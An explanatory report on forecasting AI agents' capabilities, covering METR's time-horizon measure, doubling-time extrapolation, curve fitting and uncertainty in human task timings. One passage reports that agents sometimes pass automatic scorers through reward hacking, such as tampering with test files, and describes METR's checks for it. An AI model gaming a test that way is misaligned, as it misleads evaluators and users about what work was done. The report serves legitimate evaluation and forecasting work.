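# Forecasting what AI agents will be able to do in the next year, and planning when the forecasts are uncertain

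## What a forecast of AI agents has to predict

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. Agents write and test software, manage calendars, and read and change files, often working for minutes or hours before a person reviews their work. Ordinary computer users began giving them work at the start of 2026, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

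Forecasters try to predict what AI agents will be able to do six to eighteen months ahead. Governments want these forecasts because a new rule or training programme can take that long to prepare, and agents change a great deal in the meantime. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning document from GO-Science, the UK government's science office, cites measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In March 2024, the best models could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. By February 2026, they could do so on tasks that take a person 12 hours.

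### From chat model to agent

*AI Agents Explained*, by the software developer Trevor Lasn, compares fixing a bug with a chat model and with an agent. With a chat model, the developer describes the bug, pastes the suggested code into the program, and, when it doesn't work, copies the error message into the chat and tries again. An agent given the same request opens the files, finds the bug, writes a fix and runs the tests itself. If a test fails, it tries a different fix and runs the tests again. Once they all pass, it saves the change to the project. The underlying model can be the same in both cases.

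The agent also has a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In each round of the loop, the scaffold sends the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far, the model outputs an action such as opening a file, and the scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, similarly distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts.

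Some agents stop at appropriate points in a task to ask a person what to do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a case from the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

Agents are harder to predict than chat models because they work through long chains of steps, each of which builds on the last. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't fix its mistakes will complete a 100-step job about 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it will complete the job about 61% of the time. Real agents recover from some of their errors, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how a modest improvement in a model can take an agent from usually failing at a job to usually completing it.

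### Four things a forecast may be about

"Agents will do a day's work by next December" is an ambiguous forecast. It could concern any of these:

- what the best model can do in a test, where researchers choose the scaffold, the instructions and the budget;
- what a product on sale can do for the customer who buys it;
- what people actually use agents for, and how much;
- what follows in the economy, in output, wages and jobs.

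An AI product can improve while the model inside it stays the same. GO-Science expects such gains even if AI progress slows sharply, as companies find new ways to build models into useful systems. But Bengio and colleagues find that AI systems often do worse in real conditions than in tests, and that outsiders know little about the unreleased systems companies run internally.

People can be slow to adopt a good product, even in the company that makes it. Through August 2025, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, accounted for less than 10% of the average OpenAI employee's AI use, measured in tokens, the word fragments by which companies meter these systems. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's engineers switched to Codex in December 2025, and its lawyers, recruiters and finance staff in about April 2026. These employees had free access and worked alongside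 the people who built Codex, so a hospital or a tax office will probably take longer to adopt such a tool.

Forecasting the effect on jobs is a further step. When GO-Science revised its scenarios in 2026, it separated "labour displacement" from "adoption" to distinguish AI's effect on employment from how widely people use it. It also allows for a future in which people make little use of very capable agents because access is scarce, or because laws and habits hinder adoption.

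A forecaster can overestimate test scores and underestimate revenue in the same year. In December 2024 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, registered predictions for the end of 2025. Most test scores were lower than Cotra had predicted, but the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached an annual rate of $30.5 billion, against a prediction of about $17 billion. Part of the revenue miss may come from a doubtful figure for 2024.

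Most of the forecasts that get attention predict test results, because a test produces a score that can be checked on a known date. Policymakers usually need to know what agents on the market will do, how reliably and at what price, because those are the agents that regulators and public buyers will deal with. A labour ministry also needs a forecast of their use. For dangerous misuse, a test of the best model is more relevant, because one skilled attacker with a well-built scaffold can do the damage and how the average customer uses the product hardly matters.

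### Reading a forecast aloud

Whatever it predicts, a forecast a year out should be a probability distribution, which is a range of outcomes with odds attached. A single number leaves out how wrong the forecast is likely to be, and plans often depend on the size of that error.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would have reported by 31 December 2026, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

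Cotra thought the figure was as likely as not to be above 24 hours, with one chance in five that it would be below 15, one in five that it would be above 40, and three in five that it would be in between. Cotra doubted that METR could measure a horizon as long as 40 hours, so that number is a guess at the true value and may never appear in a published result.

A ministry might want a safeguard in place before agents can do a 40-hour week of software work with a 50% chance of success. If it planned by the median forecast alone, it would leave the job until 2027. Under the full forecast, there is a one in five chance that this would be too late. The forecaster doesn't need to decide whether that risk is tolerable, which depends on what the safeguard costs and what it prevents.

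Proving a distribution right or wrong takes a long run of results. Out of twenty outcomes, about four should land above the 80th percentile, and if ten do, the forecasts are too low.

### Doubling times, logarithmic scales and saturation

Cotra's range extends further above the median (16 hours) than below it (9 hours) because time horizons have grown exponentially. Such growth is usually described by its doubling time, which is how long a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate takes to double. If the time horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every six months, it reaches 2 hours after six months, 4 after a year and 8 after eighteen months. The first half-year adds one hour and the third adds four, at the same percentage rate. The value after a time *t* is the starting value times 2 to the power *t/d*, where *d* is the doubling time.

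METR (2026) estimates that the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, a rate that multiplies it by about 3.6 in a year. Growth since 2024 looks faster. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, Fox puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly elevenfold growth a year.

Charts of this kind of growth often use a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 hour to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 4 to 8 or from 20 to 40. Steady doubling makes a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes a steeper one. The drawback is that 20 hours and 40 hours look close together.

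Measured in doublings, Cotra's forecast looks almost evenly spread around its median of 24 hours. When Cotra made the forecast, the record horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. From there, 15 hours is 1.6 doublings away, 24 hours is 2.3 and 40 hours is 3.1. Cotra's later essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and that Cotra set the median higher in case growth had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours. That is an increase of 1.3 doublings, more than half of the 2.3 that the median allowed for the whole period.

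A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems, has a ceiling that a time horizon in principle lacks. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks, the longest of which takes a person 8 hours. A model that can do tasks of up to an hour would score 40, a later one that can do a full day's work would score 97, and a third that can do tasks that take a week would score 99. Someone who extrapolated from these scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that their scores no longer show which is more capable.

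*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) attributes rapid saturation to the narrow range of difficulty that any one benchmark covers, and notes that this makes long-run extrapolation difficult. METR's tests are running into a similar problem because long tasks are expensive to build and to time. Its January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed human experts on only 5 of them and used estimated times for the rest.

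### Where to look for signs

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends basing the choice of indicators on what decision-makers can observe and act on rather than on theories of intelligence. For agents, the observable indicators fall into four groups.

| Family | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: computing power, spending | How much effort developers are putting into future models | What that effort will yield |
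| Test results | What a model can do on tasks with checkable answers | How it copes with open-ended work |
| Use: revenue, tasks delegated | What people think worth paying for or handing over | Whether the agent did the work well |
| Signs from inside the developers | What agents do before the public gets them | Anything the company prefers to withhold |

The inputs to AI progress are large and fairly easy to see. According to GO-Science, capital spending by the biggest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe the data-centre plans as a bet, and think it plausible that shortages of data or energy will still slow progress before 2030.

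Test results are the most precise of the four, but that precision can be misleading. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that the evaluations behind much recent excitement use narrow tasks with easily verified results. In open-ended research, a researcher often can't tell for some time whether an idea is working, and has to abandon ideas that aren't.

Data on how people use agents have become much richer since agents went on general sale. OpenAI estimates that by May 2026, 70.2% of a sample of individual Codex users had requested at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had requested one that would take more than eight hours. A language model estimated the task lengths from transcripts, and OpenAI calls the estimates directional. The percentages reflect what users requested, whether or not the agent completed it.

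AI developers use their models before selling them, so evidence from inside these companies comes early, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, using an index based partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, which had unusual access to the company, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged AI assistance the likely main cause. As The Rundown AI notes, this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) read the same METR report and concluded in *AI is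 dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

### Agents at the end of 2026

Agents can now finish many tasks on their own that would take a person several hours, but they fail at many others. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some of the rise since March may come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents. Researchers still complain about the agents' research judgement, though one told OpenAI they had "no confidence" that humans would keep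 their advantage in ideas.

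## Measuring agents by the length of task they can complete

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to express test results in a unit that people understand. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) pointed out that AI models were improving quickly on benchmarks but couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. METR suggested that agents often have the skills for each step of a job but fail to string many steps together. If that is right, longer tasks should be harder for agents. METR did find that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model can complete it.

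METR measures a horizon by timing people on a set of tasks, running an agent on the same tasks, and fitting a curve to the agent's results.

### Timing the people

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A task might be to write a working function or to train a program to sort data into categories. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Every task comes with written instructions and an automatic scorer, so METR can only use tasks whose result a program can check.

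The people METR times are skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its results. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that each task typically has about four human attempts.

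METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. With two completion times, this is the square root of their product, and with three, the cube root. If one person finishes in 1 hour and another in 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. In a geometric mean, a person who takes twice as long as usual and one who takes half as long cancel out exactly, which suits tasks that range from seconds to days.

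Some tasks never yield a usable time, for instance because too few people complete them. METR then uses an expert's estimate, or the time someone took while checking the task for faults. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of all the tasks fall into this group.

The people METR hires to time its tasks have never seen the project before. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says their times probably overstate how long the work would take someone who does it every day. An engineer who knows the code could finish many of the "2-hour" tasks sooner.

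### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. METR then runs the agent six times on every task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs in all, each with a limit on time and tokens.

An agent can sometimes pass the automatic scorer without doing the work, for example by tampering with the test file, which is known as reward hacking. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens, since too few can make a capable model look weak. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, and longer if the software breaks or a task needs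 repair.

The testing software can affect the result. In January 2026 METR moved from its in-house system, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares five models on the same tasks in both systems. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o showed a statistically significant difference in task scores. Both did better in Vivaria, probably because its scaffold happened to suit them.

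### Fitting the curve

METR now has a record of the agent's successes and failures, along with the human time for each task. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)))

The symbols mean the following:

- P(success) is the predicted probability that the agent completes the task.
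- t is the length of the task, in human expert working time.
- h₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t.
- β is the slope, a positive number that sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
- log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, so log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t is the number of doublings it takes to get from t to h₅₀. It is negative if the task is longer than the horizon.
- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

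When t equals h₅₀, the difference between the logarithms is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is 1/2, so the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The fitted h₅₀ and β are the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

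We can calculate β for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, from its 50% and 80% horizons. METR put the 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so β times the number of doublings from 25 minutes to 137 minutes must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. That is 2.454 doublings, so β is 1.386 divided by 2.454, or about 0.565.

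With both numbers in hand, the formula predicts GPT-5's success at any length:

| Task length for a human expert | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

An agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%, so GPT-5 should fail at one in seven tasks that take a person 15 minutes and complete about a quarter of those that take a full working day. A company that needs dependable work should therefore plan around tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon. An agency worried about misuse should also consider tasks longer than the horizon, because an attacker who can tolerate many failures may need only one success.

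METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but none at 99%. On the curve above, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. To measure it properly, METR would need many more tasks of that length, which are hard to design and time. A few broken tasks could also distort the result.

METR also gives each estimate a 95% confidence interval. To calculate it, METR repeatedly draws a random sample from its task families, tasks and runs, refits the curve to each sample, and takes the range that contains 95% of the resulting estimates. For GPT-5, the interval was 68 to 281 minutes, roughly half to twice the central estimate.

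METR's original method gives each agent its own slope. Nguyen and Fithian found, as METR's researchers had, that a single slope for all agents better predicts results on tasks left out of the fit. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. At GPT-5's slope, that fraction is a little under a fifth.

### What a 2-hour horizon means

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be the length of time an agent can work on its own. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They can often write a program in one go, and they have less to look up.

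An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks near its horizon may succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

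The pattern holds across agents. Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs by agent and task, and in 83% of the groups the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, METR's curve would predict about 60%. Someone deciding whether to use an agent may therefore learn far more from a trial on their own kind of task than from the published horizon. Retrying after a failure will often not help, because the agent fails on something about the task that human time doesn't capture.

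METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

A horizon applies only to the kind of task METR used to measure it. METR has found similar exponential growth in horizons in other fields, but the horizons themselves are very different lengths, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Most jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, which is one reason an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day of somebody's job.

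### How much depends on the human times

If METR had hired faster people, every task would look shorter and every agent's horizon would be lower. METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have beaten its contractors' times. Using slower contractors raises the horizons, while leaving out failed attempts lowers them. When someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours, but METR discards the attempt because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. METR thinks different conventions about human times could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

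The effect may be considerably larger. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation without treating the human times as exactly known. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 10 hours could be anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

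The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the doubling time. If METR's contractors are all twice as slow as they should be, a rise from 2 hours to 8 is really a rise from 1 hour to 4, which is still two doublings. Forecasters can therefore trust the growth rate more than the level. But both would be wrong if the strongest people attempted the hardest tasks. METR would then have underestimated the length of those tasks compared with the easy ones, and the true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data and asked METR for more.

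Tasks also don't get harder at a steady rate as they get longer. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used data from 26 agents to estimate how difficulty rises with time. METR's assumption is close to correct over most of the range, but difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so an agent that can do the 3-minute tasks can nearly do the 30-minute ones. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both look the same on METR's chart.

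The correction mostly affects GPT-4-era models, whose horizons fell within that range. Some of their re-estimated horizons lie outside METR's confidence intervals. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest agents.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's first set of 170 tasks, now known as Time Horizon 1.0, included only 14 that would take a person eight hours or more. That was enough in March 2025, when agents struggled with tasks of an hour or two, but too few by the end of the year. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at just under 5 hours, with a confidence interval that reached up to 21 hours.

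Version 1.1 of METR's task suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, revised another 53, and removed 15 that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose to 31, though most of their completion times are estimates. The upper limit for Opus 4.5's time horizon fell to about 12 hours.

Changing the tasks also changed the results:

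| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Growth looked faster because the horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The doubling time for models released since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, though the models had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones, and notes that it had no strict rule for choosing them. The new doubling time is within the old confidence interval. Still, a forecaster who compares a horizon from one version with one from the other will mistake some of the effect of changing the tasks for progress.

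Within a few weeks, a new model reached the limit of what the larger task set could measure. On 20 February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a part of the fitting procedure that keeps the estimates from becoming extreme, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives the corrected 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twelve times the lower, a difference of 3.6 doublings, which would take agents about sixteen months at one doubling every 131 days.

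The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 completed most of the tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. When an agent succeeds at nearly everything up to a few hours, the 50% point depends heavily on the slope of the curve, and only a few long tasks can be used to estimate that slope. If an agent's 80% horizon is 3 hours, its 50% horizon would be about 12 hours with a slope of 0.7 and more than 20 hours with a slope of 0.5. This sensitivity also explains how a technical mistake in the fitting could shift a published result by more than two hours.

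In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the version 1.1 tasks. A score above 16 hours shows that an agent is very capable, but it is poor evidence of whether the agent's true horizon is 17 hours or 50.

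The formula can still produce predictions beyond the ceiling, but they need the same warning. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope, it predicts a 32% chance of completing a 40-hour task. No task in version 1.1 is that long, so METR could not have checked this prediction.

Mythos Preview was the last model on the version 1.1 chart. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. It says it has limited capacity and doesn't promise to cover every release, so a gap in the chart is not evidence that progress has paused.

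Longer tasks were the obvious remedy, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called for much longer ones. But four human attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work, and twenty such tasks would take 3,200, before allowing for people who fail or give up. Cotra doubted that METR's evaluation team could build enough suitable tasks to measure the best agents through the end of 2026. By then, agents had already managed some very well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run). The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured horizons.

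### The longer tasks of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which measures public models on skills relevant to AI research and development. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. It also includes more open-ended work, some of which calls for judgement, where models remain weaker.

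Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, drawing on a report by The Information, that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026. The record in February was about 12 hours.

The fitted doubling time is 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. This is in line with the version 1.1 results, which were 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. METR's original figure, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months, but news coverage of the update can give the impression that the growth rate has barely changed since METR began. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling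 time in the original plot as four months.

To reach its higher ceiling, the new suite relies mostly on estimates of how long tasks take humans. An expert's estimate for a 15-minute task is easy to check by having someone do the task, but for a task of several weeks there may be nothing to check the estimate against. If the estimates are twice as long as they should be, the horizon will be too, and agents will appear to be 3.6 months further along than they are. If experts overestimate the longest tasks more than the shorter ones, the doubling time will also come out too short. This was less of a concern in 2025, when most of METR's times came from people who had done the tasks.

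One partial check is to infer difficulty from the agents' results. A task that only the strongest agents complete must be harder than one that nearly all of them complete, whatever its estimated length for a person. Nguyen and Fithian used this approach, called item response theory, to find the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. It can show that a task estimated at 40 hours is no harder for agents than one estimated at 10 hours, but not which estimate is wrong, or whether both are right and the extra hours don't make the task harder for an agent.

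The relationship between how long a task takes a human and how difficult it is may change again for tasks longer than a day. Difficulty could level off, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, in which case a small improvement in a model could extend its time horizon from two days to two weeks. Difficulty could also climb more steeply, so that a much better model might have only a slightly longer one.

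## Extending the trend, and how the result depends on the line chosen

The simplest way to forecast the time horizon is to draw a straight line through past results on a logarithmic scale and continue it. This takes four steps:

1. Choose the models, usually those at or near the record when they came out.
2. Fit the line log₂ h = a + b·d, where h is a model's horizon and d is its release date in months.
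3. Read off the doubling time. The slope b is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time D is 1/b.
4. Project forward with h(T) = h₀ · 2^(T/D), where h₀ is the starting horizon and T is the number of months ahead.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of about 5 hours. With a doubling time of 7 months, the 13 months from then to the end of 2026 contain 1.86 doublings, which gives a forecast of 18 hours. A doubling time of 4 months gives 48 hours, and 3.6 months gives 61 hours.

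| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 13 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 9 hours | 18 hours | 30 hours |
| 4 months | 14 hours | 48 hours | 113 hours |
| 3.6 months | 16 hours | 61 hours | 160 hours |

Seven months is METR's original estimate, and 4 months is close to its rate for models released since 2023. Kinniment and colleagues published the 3.6-month figure in November 2026, so it was not available at the start of this example.

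An error in the starting horizon changes every forecast by the same factor, so if Opus 4.5's true horizon was half the measured one, every number in the table should be halved. But an error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The horizon on the fastest line is 1.75 times the horizon on the slowest after six months, and more than five times after eighteen.

### The window matters more than the fit

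*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) cites METR's R² of 0.98 for the line, meaning that release date accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. With 15 frontier models, the textbook formula for the error in a regression slope gives a 95% margin of about 9%, which turns the 7-month forecast of 18 hours into a range of 16 to 20. The formula treats every horizon as exactly known, so the true margin is larger, but doubling it only widens the range to about 15 to 23 hours.

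Changing which models go into the fit has a much larger effect. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The table uses these doubling times and METR's to project from a time horizon of 5 hours to the end of 2026.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for end of 2026 |
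|---|---|---|
| All years to August 2025 | 210 days | 18 hours |
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| 2024 only | 185 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2023, METR's version 1.0 tasks | 165 days | 26 hours |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 38 hours |
| Since 2023, version 1.1 tasks | 131 days | 41 hours |
| Since 2024, version 1.1 tasks | 2.9 months | 112 hours |

Fitting the trend to a longer window makes it less sensitive to any one unusual model, but slower to reflect a change in the growth rate. The data alone can't show which window is better, so the forecaster has to decide whether the growth rate changed in 2024.

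The result also depends on which models within a window are used. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects the 80% horizon to the end of 2030 using only the 10 of 32 models with "gpt" in their names. That rule leaves out OpenAI's o1 and o3, which set records, and includes gpt-oss-120b, which didn't. The projection also runs 61 months past the last model. In that time, a 7-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 420, and a 4-month doubling time multiplies it by about 39,000.

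### Cotra's forecast and its revision

Cotra's January 2026 forecast had a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of 5.7 months from a starting point of 5 hours. The 20th percentile, 15 hours, implies 8.2 months, and the 80th, 40 hours, implies 4.3. Cotra therefore gave only a one-in-five chance of growth faster than the post-2023 rate that METR published two weeks later in version 1.1.

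Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was then measured at about 12 hours in February. On 5 March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the confidence interval was so wide, and found the model's results on the hardest tasks more persuasive. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured.

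The revision combines a higher starting point with a faster rate. A line that starts at 12 hours in early February and doubles every 7 months reaches 36 hours after eleven months, so the new starting point alone would have raised the median by half. Reaching 100 hours in that time requires a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The roughly 40 hours reported for the best public models in November falls between the January median and the March guess. METR changed its tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the January forecast seems to have been too low and the March one too high.

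Restarting the line from the latest record can make the forecast too high. A model that sets a record is more likely than most to have been overestimated by chance, and the projection carries that whole error forward. On the 4-month line, Opus 4.6 would have measured a little under 8 hours. Starting from the fitted line gives a single surprising result less influence.

### Constant growth or accelerating growth

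METR defends the exponential because it fits the data. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, a constant doubling time fit much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. The exponential also isn't built into the method. Nguyen and Fithian, who don't dispute the growth, point out that the horizons are estimated without using release dates.

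The 2026 results make a constant rate over the whole period harder to defend. When METR combined its new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the points fit a straight line slightly less well. Growth has also been faster among recent models. On the version 1.1 tasks, the horizon rose from 2 hours 1 minute for o3 in April 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.8 months. Both horizons are well above the range of 2 to 30 minutes where difficulty barely rises with task length, so that effect can't explain the faster growth.

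Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, and AI companies have deliberately trained models in both. Epoch found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A forecaster can therefore use the faster rate with more confidence for software than for legal work.

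Two forecasters moved towards the faster rate in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. They cited METR's new task set, further analysis of the old results, and new models that stayed on the fast trend.

Growth could also keep accelerating. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then grows from 5 hours to 10 hours after 4 months, 20 hours after 7.6 months and 40 hours after 10.8 months. It reaches 66 hours at the end of 2026 and grows without limit as it approaches the 40-month mark, in early 2029.

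Cotra gives a reason why something like an infinite horizon could happen. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to split between several people, but a month-long project divides fairly well, and a project of many person-years should nearly always be divided. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because breaking up a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

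The other reason to expect acceleration is that AI now helps to build AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate.

The late-2026 results favour a doubling time shorter than the original 7 months, but they can't show whether it is still shrinking. The accelerating curve reaches 66 hours at the end of 2026 and a constant 3.6-month doubling time gives 61 hours, a difference too small for any available test to detect. By the end of 2027 the two would differ by a factor of more than five.

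### A return to slower growth

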